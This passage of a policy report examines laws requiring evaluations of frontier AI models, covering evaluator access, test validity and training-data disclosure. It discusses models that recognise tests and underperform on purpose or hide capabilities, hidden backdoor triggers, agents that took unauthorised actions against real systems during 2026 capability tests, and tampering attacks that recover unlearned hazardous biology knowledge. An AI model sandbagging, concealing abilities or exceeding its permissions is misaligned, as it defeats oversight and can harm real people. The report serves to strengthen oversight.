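By Schwab and colleagues' count, only two of the six binding provisions apply to the company that built the model: the EU's Article 55(1)(a) and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. Their abstract contradicts this count, stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The official English contents list from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) supports the abstract. Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness",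 whereas Article 32 is titled "Obligation to ensure AI safety". A title doesn't settle what an article requires, but "support" suggests that Article 30 doesn't impose a duty to test. It is safer to treat the EU provision as the only clear case in the sample. South Korea does have binding duties to assess and manage risk, which the researchers counted separately.

The survey also shows that governments rarely specify a standard. The provisions name 16 mechanisms, such as safety testing, audits and certification, but most leave out the benchmark, the threshold and what counts as failure. Of the 136 provisions, 90 allow or require self-assessment, and 30 allow or require assessment by an independent third party. Only two mention human uplift studies, which come closest to measuring whether a model makes a dangerous person more dangerous. These two are the EU's Code and the UK AI Security Institute's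 description of its own work.

The researchers generally recorded one provision for each section of a document, so a long guideline can outweigh a short but powerful law in these counts. They also chose the 20 jurisdictions deliberately, and the sample doesn't cover the American states or China. The counts are still good evidence that most governments have asked for tests without deciding what it means to pass one.

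### Is evaluation too immature to require?

Governments may have left open what developers must evaluate, and to what standard, because nobody knows what the law should require. On this view, the science of evaluation is too young to put into law, and a mandate would force companies to produce numbers that look rigorous but mean little.

According to El Filali and Bedar, details as small as the spacing in a prompt can greatly change a model's score. They also describe how benchmarks that once lasted for years now become too easy within months, so a benchmark named in a statute could be useless before the statute took effect. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which the same test gave noticeably different results across ten runs. The paper also criticizes Meta for testing the safety of Llama 3 by measuring whether it would comply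 with harmful requests, because Meta released the model's weights and users could cheaply remove the safeguards that the test relied on.

Tests can also miss what a model can do. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describe the usual reasoning behind a safety claim. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design simpler tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they conclude that it is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, show that this conclusion depends on several assumptions:

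- The evaluators thought of every important way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the simpler task would also fail the dangerous one.
- The evaluators brought out everything the model can do.

The virology quiz relies on all three assumptions, and the last is plainly false, because the testers asked each question once and left the safety training in place. Better testers could fix that. A model that recognizes a test and deliberately does badly is a much harder problem. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model could fail those on purpose too. Evaluators who can examine the model's internal computations may have other ways to catch this.

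Predicting what the next model will be able to do takes further assumptions. Developers often plan to watch for early warning signs, such as a model completing part of a dangerous task, and to stop when they appear. This works only if the signs come early enough for someone to notice them before the model becomes dangerous, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently show that they will.

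Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. A law that requires more testing should therefore also require developers to contain the models they test.

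### Making developers defend their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that the law require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. Developers would publish the list unless doing so was dangerous, for instance because it would reveal a new way to cause harm.

For the virology quiz, the developer would have to write something like "We assume that a model that fails these 100 questions cannot help anyone make a virus." Few companies would want to sign that statement. The proposal works even though the science is immature, because it gives regulators and experts a specific claim to question instead of only a score.

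The second half of the proposal, which is much more demanding, would have regulators stop development if an evaluation revealed unacceptable danger or if a developer couldn't justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some of them for misuse by people, but see no current way to do so for harm that a model causes by acting on its own. Applied strictly today, their rule could halt work on the most capable models. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature that wouldn't could still require developers to declare and justify their assumptions, without the automatic halt.

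Rules that officials can update answer a different part of the objection, the worry that the law will freeze today's methods. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could do more harm than good. They propose a group of independent researchers, housed within the bodies that the EU AI Act created, to keep evaluation standards current. The standards would aim at four qualities:

- **Internal validity.** The result is true of the test itself, and doesn't depend on an accident of wording or a small sample.
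- **External validity.** The result says something about how the model behaves in the real world.
- **Reproducibility.** Someone who repeats the test in the same way gets a consistent result.
- **Portability.** Other organizations can run the test on their own systems without much extra work.

A regulator can use these criteria to reject a bad evaluation without prescribing a particular good one. For example, the virology quiz might be reproducible and portable, but its external validity is poor.

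The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers choose their methods. Each applicant for a license would submit its proposed benchmarks and methods and a plan for keeping them current. The under secretary would have to revoke the license of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete, and would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, likes that verifiers would compete and improve their methods.

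Because of this flexibility, two verifiers could both follow the law, examine the same model by different methods, and reach opposite conclusions. The bill would let the under secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, which could narrow the differences. The under secretary could also order another assessment to check a finding. Officials would need enough expertise to tell a better method from a more lenient one.

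### Where the objection still holds

Because the science of evaluation is immature, good results are less reliable than bad ones. If a model walks a tester through making a dangerous virus, the evaluators have learned something important even if the test was crude. If it doesn't, they may have learned only that this tester failed to get the answer. A law can reasonably require a developer to respond to a bad result today, but treating a good result as proof of safety is much riskier, and a numerical pass mark encourages people to do so.

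The objection is therefore weak against duties to run tests, document them and defend the assumptions behind them, but strong against any rule that clears a model for release because it scored well. It is strongest for models that might act on their own or recognize when someone is testing them, since a more capable model may also be better at hiding what it can do. The objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act's outside standard, because a verifier would have to weigh benefits and risks that nobody can yet measure well. The law should treat the verifier's verdict as an informed judgment.

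## Giving evaluators access to the model

The weight an evaluator's judgment deserves depends partly on what the evaluator could examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build leading AI models, reports that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of those models had only the access that ordinary users have. Only a few had early or privileged access. If a law requires evaluation but lets the developer decide how much access to give, evaluators could therefore write careful reports on models they were barely able to examine.

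### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to find out why the model in the virology example refused or failed most of the developer's questions.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | Ask questions as a customer would | Does the released product refuse obvious requests? |
| The model before release | Ask many questions through a private connection | Will the planned product give dangerous help? |
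| A version without safeguards | Ask a version that has no training to refuse, with its filters turned off | How much could the model help if the safeguards failed? |
| Raw reasoning | Read the steps the model writes before its answer | Did it lack the knowledge, or did it hold back? |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to give each answer | How close did it come to a dangerous answer? |
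| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little more on chosen examples | Is the knowledge missing or only suppressed? |
| Weights and internal computations | Trace and alter the calculations behind an answer | Does the model contain knowledge that it doesn't show? |
| Hosting infrastructure | Inspect the servers, filters and settings around the model | Is this the version that people actually use? |

Asking questions is a poor way to find rare failures. If the model gives useful help in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. Customers who try a million times will get help about 1,000 times. Access to the model's output probabilities partly solves this problem. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can see from a single query how likely the model is to choose each answer, instead of asking hundreds of times and counting.

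A model's internal computations can sometimes provide evidence that it lacks a behavior. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' political views. An evaluator could chat with it for weeks without noticing any pandering. It would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander if the evaluator couldn't tell from its internal computations whether a user was liberal or conservative, because a model that doesn't represent a user's politics can't easily cater to them. Methods for reading these computations are still imperfect.

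Access to the infrastructure matters because a developer rarely runs just one version of a model. It may also have research versions, previews for partners and versions for particular customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests can change the risk even if the underlying model stays the same. An evaluator who tests only the flagship product could assess it correctly and still misjudge the risk from the company's other versions.

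Researchers usually sort these kinds of access into black-box, grey-box (intermediate) and white-box, but they disagree about which kinds belong in each category. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as something that requires white-box access or a close substitute. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. They also classify access to raw reasoning and to versions without safeguards as black-box, although ordinary customers may get neither. A statute that guaranteed "grey-box access" would lead to disputes about what the evaluator could do, so a drafter should list the kinds of access by name.

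### Evidence that access changes the findings

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, outside tests of leading proprietary models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, mostly black-box. They reviewed existing research, without running a new experiment, and argued that a model has too many possible inputs to check, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. An evaluator who sees only a refusal also can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer, so it's hard to judge what would happen if someone got around the filter.

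White-box access lets an evaluator search for failures with less guesswork, by calculating which changes to an input push the model toward a bad answer. Casper and colleagues noted that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading closed models of the time, using full access to open models. They concluded that deeper access allows much more scrutiny, and that people need to know what access an auditor had to interpret the audit properly.

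*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests show how a system behaves, work on any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. If a regulator wants to know whether a customer-service chatbot gives wrong information about refunds, asking it about refunds is a good test. Dangerous abilities are harder to test this way because ordinary questions may not bring them out, so evaluators may want more access for that purpose.

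Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how much difference this makes. They took an open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and applied eight methods meant to make it "unlearn" hazardous biology. They saved the model at several points during each process and added one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the biology knowledge in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's internal computations or weights.

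The results for the method that removed the knowledge most successfully, while leaving the model's other abilities intact, show why access matters:

| Stage | Score on the hazardous biology test |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| After unlearning | 26% |
| After the best of the five prompt attacks | 28% |
| After the best of the six tampering attacks | 66% |

An evaluator who could only change the prompt would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, when tampering with the model would have revealed nearly all of it. The comparison favors black-box testing, since some of the prompt attacks used information from inside the model to find effective wording.

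On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The researchers also tried attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. Fine-tuning used no more than 128 examples. So little training suggests that the models were mostly recovering old knowledge rather than learning the subject afresh.

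These results don't transfer directly to the models that the laws cover. All 65 models came from one small model. The test was also multiple-choice, so a high score shows that a model knows some hazardous biology, but not that it could guide someone through making a weapon. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

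How to interpret a fine-tuning result also depends on how the developer will release the model. If the weights will be public, or customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the test measures something users can do. Otherwise, it gives a cautious estimate that may exceed what any customer could get from the model, though it still helps evaluators judge what a thief could do with stolen weights. The legal case for fine-tuning access is therefore strongest for models with open weights or a fine-tuning service.

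### The European Commission's power

The strongest access rule in force is Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information the Commission has already requested is insufficient. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

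Paragraph 3 of the article allows the Commission to request access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, or through other suitable technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. Before the Commission requests access, its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.

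This left plenty of room to argue over what counted as access. A developer might have offered only a slow connection to the finished product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set more detailed rules in July 2026. Article 2 requires the Commission's access decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, as well as the deadline.

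The decision may also set minimum speed and capacity, because a developer could ruin a test by limiting either one, even without refusing anything. An evaluator who can send only 10 questions a minute needs about a week of nonstop querying to ask 100,000.

The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. It may include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the regulation allows it to go further. Employee access is a useful benchmark because if a developer builds its staff a better tool for examining its models, the Commission can ask to use it too, even if the rules haven't been amended.

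The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. This covers obstacles the drafters didn't think of, such as an account that locks after an evaluator asks too many alarming questions. But the Commission can't demand everything in every case. For example, it would have difficulty justifying a demand for the model's weights as appropriate if it only wanted to check whether a developer had kept its documentation up to date.

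The Commission can also require the developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions would learn what the Commission suspects, and might train its next model to handle those questions well without fixing the underlying problem.

However, logs are also a standard way to catch theft. If the developer turns them off, it may not notice that someone is using an evaluator's account to copy the weights. One compromise would be to record who connected and how much data left the system, but not what the evaluator asked. The regulation permits this because it allows the Commission to disable logging only to the extent necessary.

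It is less clear how early the Commission can use these powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act covers unreleased models only weakly, so a developer could argue that the Commission has to wait.

The Commission began with a less intrusive power, requesting information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests. This follows the order that Article 92 sets out for checking compliance.

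### American access clauses

In the United States, the access rules apply to private auditors and verifiers that the developer hires. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement. Their laws therefore don't establish an auditor who could demand access. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) with the text of the FRONTIER Act published by Rep. Trahan's office.

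| | Illinois auditor | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other information reasonably necessary | The same |
| When | Not specified | Timely | Timely, on request |
| Security rules the developer may impose | Limits on notes and copying, on-site review, confidentiality | The same | Reasonable rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
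| Limits on access in the report | No express duty to state them | No express duty to state them | The report must describe any material limit |

The term "materials" in the Illinois law clearly covers documents, and the law explicitly includes unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. It is less clear whether the term covers models, or whether an auditor can insist on interviewing an engineer. The law requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. An auditor could argue that this makes interviews necessary, because it would be difficult to do without speaking to any of those people. The "materials" clause would still be stronger if it mentioned staff and systems.

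This weakness does less harm in a compliance audit than it would in a test of the model. To check whether a developer kept a promise to repeat the virology test without the safety training, the auditor mainly needs the test records. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would need more, because they would judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Their right to access "systems" probably includes the model, but the bill doesn't mention weights, fine-tuning or versions without safeguards. A developer could claim that a verifier reasonably needs only ordinary queries. The under secretary of commerce could prevent this dispute by listing the necessary kinds of access in the minimum requirements for assessments.

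The bill would give developers less freedom to restrict verifiers than to restrict auditors. Neither the Illinois law nor the bill's audit clause requires restrictions on auditors to be narrow, and a ban on taking notes, for example, could make an auditor's work much harder. Restrictions on verifiers would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, but the verifier clause lists only two aims for them, protecting trade secrets and protecting confidential business information. The audit clause also lists cybersecurity, national security and public safety. Model weights would normally count as trade secrets, but a transcript in which a model explains how to make a weapon might not. Congress could add public safety to the verifier clause and still require restrictions to be narrow.

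Without a duty to report limits on access, readers can't tell whether an evaluation that found no danger was complete. Suppose a verifier asks to fine-tune the virology model and the developer refuses. If the verifier reported only that it found no dangerous capability, the report would be accurate but misleading. Under the bill, the verifier would have to disclose the refusal if it was a material limit. Auditors in Illinois must describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, which may allow an expert to work out what was missing, but nothing expressly requires them to disclose what they asked for and didn't get. This gap would be one of the easiest to fix, since it takes only a sentence in the law and a paragraph in the report.

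The European Commission can demand very deep access, but only when it has decided to evaluate a model. The American rules are vaguer but apply routinely, every year for auditors and continuously for verifiers. A legislature could combine the two approaches by giving routine evaluators a right to the same access as the developer's own staff, as far as their task requires it.

### How much access, and for how long

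Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to give their outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Depending on the circumstances, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that they believe match these standards. They based the levels on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

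| Level | Access to the model | Working days | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, versions without safeguards, raw reasoning | At least 20 | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and the responses of safety filters | At least 20 | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal computations and filters | More than 20 | A larger jump, when the release decision depends on the result |

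Each level also comes with more information about the model, such as how the developer tested it. Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could already provide AL2, because the remaining security risks are manageable. AL3 is more experimental.

The developer is supposed to give deeper access to a more dangerous model, but the evaluator may need deeper access to find out how dangerous the model is. A regulator could start every new model at AL2 and allow less access only for minor updates. This would cost more than relying on the developer's estimate, but it would prevent a developer from avoiding scrutiny by underestimating its model's risk.

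Time is as important as technical access. Charnock and colleagues describe access periods ranging from none before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days, but they found no sign that any leading developer had allowed more than 20. The Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but developers often gave far less in 2025. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

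In one to three weeks, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, build the software that a model needs for complicated tasks, or repeat a test that went wrong. A short evaluation can therefore miss a dangerous ability, or exaggerate one if nobody has time to check a surprising result.

Developers can partly make up for a shorter evaluation period by providing output probabilities, so that evaluators need fewer samples, or by sharing documents that save time. But deeper access generally takes longer to use. An evaluator who receives the full weights on Monday and must report on Friday may learn little more than one who has only an API. Some flaws, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, are very hard to find without access to the model's internals, however long the evaluator has.

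None of the American clauses in the table sets a minimum evaluation period. "Timely" access means the developer can't keep the evaluator waiting, but it doesn't guarantee enough time for the evaluation itself. The bill's verifiers would be less likely to run out of time because they would work with a developer continuously and report at least every six months. However, the developer wouldn't have to delay a release until the verifier had finished testing the new model. The EU's Implementing Regulation doesn't set a minimum either, but the Commission could make one a condition of its access decision.

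### Protecting secrets without blinding the evaluator

Deep access carries risks. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as its size. Evaluators who work for several developers could pass one developer's methods to another, even unintentionally. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

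Casper and colleagues reply that developers already run similar risks with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. They think technical, physical and legal protections could reduce the risk from auditors to a similar level. This is a good argument against treating evaluators as uniquely dangerous, but each additional person with access still adds some risk. Developers also have more influence over employees than over outsiders, so a law would have to provide some of the discipline that an employer normally does.

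Charnock and colleagues add that developers often accept outside assessments voluntarily, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the risks. The evidence is weaker for white-box access, because the tests developers had so far volunteered for were much shallower.

**On-site review.** Evaluators can work at the developer's offices, on its computers, so that the model's weights never leave. Nuclear inspections are a precedent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to carry them out. The AI Office may be considering something similar, since the European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts' views on "embedded evaluations" of the most capable models.

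On-site evaluators have to travel, may be unable to use their own software, and can't easily consult colleagues elsewhere. If they can't copy anything, they may also struggle to prove a finding that the developer disputes. A law could require the developer to keep the test records in a sealed file that a regulator can open.

**Structured interfaces.** A developer can build an API that lets evaluators fine-tune a model or study its internal computations without downloading the weights. Alternatively, the developer can give evaluators a mock model for developing their tests, then run the tests on the real one. Evaluators can work remotely under either arrangement, but they can do only what the interface permits and have to trust that it connects to the right model. The developer may also see the tests.

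Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem. Some outputs that look harmless can help someone reconstruct the weights, so a developer will sometimes have good reason to refuse an evaluator's request. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for deciding disputes over these refusals. It would need to be fast, since a developer could otherwise use up a 20-day evaluation by arguing.

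A **secure enclave** is a protected area of a computer chip that runs a program while hiding its data from the computer's owner. An evaluator can use one to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the tests to the developer. OpenMined, an organization that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the trials involved only small models that were not in commercial use.

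Enclaves would remove the conflict over logging, but Charnock and colleagues say that such privacy tools need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations. Current enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time. An evaluator might spend much of a short testing period getting the enclave to work, so a law shouldn't yet make enclaves the only route to deep access.

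Evaluators who leak confidential information can face penalties under contracts and professional rules. Under the EU's Implementing Regulation, experts appointed by the Commission must keep sensitive information confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. The Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. This favors large organizations over a small university group that may know more about viruses but has no secure computer system. The Commission could reduce this disadvantage by lending such a group a secure system, since the regulation accepts experts who have access to one but don't own it.

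A broad confidentiality duty can also stop an evaluator from warning anyone about a serious problem. The rules should keep the model's design and the details of dangerous answers confidential, but let the evaluator tell the regulator what went wrong and what the developer refused to provide.

Developers can give each evaluator a temporary account with only the access needed for one part of the job. One team might test the filters while another examines the security of the weights. This limits how much any one person could leak, but evaluators can miss problems that arise when parts of the system interact. For example, a filter might work well on its own but fail when the model uses a tool that the filter's testers never saw. At least one lead evaluator should therefore have access to all the findings.

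These protections do little to reduce delay, and most take time to set up. Developers can save some time by using standard contracts and appointing one person to handle evaluators' requests. They can also give evaluators unfinished versions of a model while training continues. But the model may change a lot in the last few weeks of training, so evaluators may describe a version that nobody will use. A law that allows early testing should also require developers to disclose later changes and give evaluators time to repeat their most important tests on the final version.

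## Giving evaluators data and records

An evaluator can have deep access to a model and still misread its test results. Suppose an outside evaluator sends the virology model 200 requests for dangerous help, and it refuses 184 of them, or 92%. To judge whether that score is reassuring, the evaluator also needs to know whether the developer had trained the model on those same requests, which 16 the model answered, and whether earlier runs of the test went worse.

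### How leaked questions distort a score

Test questions can get into training data by accident because developers collect huge amounts of text from the web, where people post test questions. A developer can also add them on purpose. Researchers call the result train-test overlap, or contamination.

Suppose 120 of the 200 requests were in the training data, each paired with a refusal:

| Requests | Number | Refused | Refusal rate |
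|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| Not in the training data | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| All | 200 | 184 | 92% |

Someone who wants to misuse the model will write new requests, so 80% is the better guide to what will happen. At that rate, the model gives dangerous help about one time in five, rather than one time in 12. An evaluator with a list of the overlapping requests can leave them out and recalculate in a minute. The corrected figure is less precise because it comes from only 80 requests, but the plausible range for the true rate, about 70% to 88%, is still entirely below 92%.

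The correction assumes that both groups of requests were equally easy to recognize as dangerous. If the leaked ones were more blatant, the model might have refused more of them anyway. The evaluator can check by giving all 200 requests to a model that has never seen any of them. If that model refuses both groups at about the same rate, the leak probably explains the difference.

Contamination can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as when leaked answers raise its score on a test of what it knows about viruses. A developer would be more willing to report that kind of leak than one in a refusal test, which can make the model look safer. A law should therefore require developers to report overlap between their training data and every test they rely on.

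Overlap is also hard to define. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a simple search for matching strings of words misses paraphrases, typing errors and translations. They also cite research in which models combined fragments of other texts to reproduce, word for word, passages that were not in their training data. A useful overlap record would therefore include the search method as well as the number of matches.

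### The records a rule can require

Each kind of record lets an evaluator question a different choice by the developer.

| Record | Developer choice it exposes |
|---|---|
| Description of the training data | What to train on and what to filter out |
| Samples of the training data | Whether to describe the data and the filtering accurately |
| Train-test overlap | Whether to remove leaked questions or count them in the score |
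| Item-by-item results | How to grade answers, and which failures to hide in an average |
| Failed and repeated runs | Which run to report and when to stop testing |
| Settings and prompts | How hard to try to bring out the model's abilities |
| Internal risk assessments | Whether to release the model despite known concerns |

A description of the training data can change how an evaluator interprets a poor score. A model that fails a virology quiz may really lack the knowledge if the developer removed all papers on dangerous viruses before training. But if the developer left thousands of those papers in, the evaluator should suspect that the model is deliberately underperforming.

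With item-by-item results, the evaluator could see whether the 16 answered requests were scattered across minor topics or were all about making a virus spread more easily, which would be much worse. The evaluator could also check the grading. Some answers begin with an apology and then give the instructions, and grading software may count them as refusals.

Failed runs matter most in tests of complicated tasks, where the testing software often breaks. Suppose a model attempts 100 laboratory planning tasks, completes 12 and fails 48, while the software crashes during the other 40. A developer can report a 12% success rate by counting the crashes as failures, although the model completed 20% of the 60 tasks that ran properly. A developer that gets refusal rates of 84%, 86%, 87%, 88% and 92% in five runs of a test can also truthfully publish only the 92%. A log of every run, including abandoned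 ones, would let an evaluator see what the developer left out.

Another team can repeat a test only if it knows the settings, such as the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts. The settings also show whether the testers made a serious effort.

Evaluators can learn about a developer's conduct from its internal risk assessments. If one shows that an employee warned managers two weeks before release that the refusal training was unreliable, the managers would have to explain why they went ahead. But employees may write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their assessments. Letting only evaluators and regulators see the assessments would reduce this problem but not remove it.

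### Public summaries and confidential access

The best-known data disclosure laws require public summaries. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (which may be given as a general range), and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information.

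The law defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, according to ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. A developer's summary should therefore cover test data too, but the law doesn't require the developer to say whether test questions were also in the data the model learned from. The closest topic in the summary is data cleaning, where a developer could mention removing test questions but would have nothing to report if it left them in.

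The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using a standard template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three sections, which cover general information, data sources, and how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. None of the sections covers test questions. Developers of free open-source models are partly exempt from the Act's documentation duties, but according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), they must still publish the summary.

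| | California AB 2013 | EU summary | FRONTIER Act verifier, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the information | Everyone | Everyone | The verifier, and federal officials on request |
| Level of detail | High-level, in any format | Six-page template | Whatever the assessment reasonably requires |
| Who must provide it | Developers of generative AI, with a few exemptions | Developers of general-purpose models | Very large frontier developers |
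| Test questions in the training data | Not required | Not required | The verifier can request a search |

In July 2026, several AI researchers and organizations defended AB 2013 in a brief to a federal appeals court. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their argument that undisclosed training data can hide contamination and other problems, which "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone". This is a good reason to give evaluators data but a weaker defense of AB 2013, because a developer could cover all of its 12 topics without revealing any contamination.

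A government could also collect the information confidentially. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers would record the amount, type and source of their training data, along with their evaluation methods and results. Developers would register each model before release and confirm or update its entry twice a year. Officials could then compare companies, but they would still be relying on the developers' own descriptions. Checking those descriptions requires samples of the data or the ability to search it.

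Public summaries let many more people spot mistakes than confidential access does. For example, a photographer might recognize a dataset that a verifier has never heard of. Public summaries and confidential records therefore work best together, with the public version detailed enough for outsiders to challenge.

### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in data transparency policy. Legislators assume that the information they require will serve their aims, that companies will disclose it accurately, and that disclosure will change what companies do. The paper calls the resulting problems the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap.

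Both laws leave a wide specification gap. Neither provides a way to look up whether a developer trained on a particular book or test question. California's legislators also weakened their bill after industry objections, changing "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and allowing developers to give ranges. OpenAI's resulting disclosure lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The same list would fit many large developers, so an evaluator learns almost nothing from it about a particular model.

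In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for the summaries that EU law requires and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. But the European Commission could not enforce the requirement until August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The search therefore shows only how little companies published before enforcement began.

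California got faster results with weaker penalties. Shen and colleagues note that AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and that penalties under the state's unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published something. One likely reason is that a vague summary takes little effort to write. The state may also enforce the law more actively than the statute suggests. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce it.

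Verifying a summary is harder than confirming that it exists. Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33% and 25%. In the template's question about whether it used public data, Microsoft answered that it follows the laws on personal information. This kind of scoring exposes missing and evasive answers, but a false answer could still score well if it were clear and complete.

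Even a court can struggle to find out what data a company used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge called the idea that Meta had used only nine "rather fanciful". The plaintiffs had a judge who could question Meta's lawyers, unlike someone reading a summary on a company's website.

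The impact gap arises because even accurate information may change nothing. Customers may not understand it, or may have no alternative if every good model uses similar data. Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing everything that might apply. Shen and colleagues compare this to what happened after a new American allergen law, when more food labels listed sesame because overreporting carried little risk. Google's California disclosure similarly states that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Evaluators are better placed than customers to use the data, because a specific finding, such as a refusal rate of 80% instead of 92%, is directly relevant to the decision to release a model.

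AB 2013 may not survive in its current form. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, argues that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law, faulting xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and, according to Popular AI, had not published a decision ten days later.

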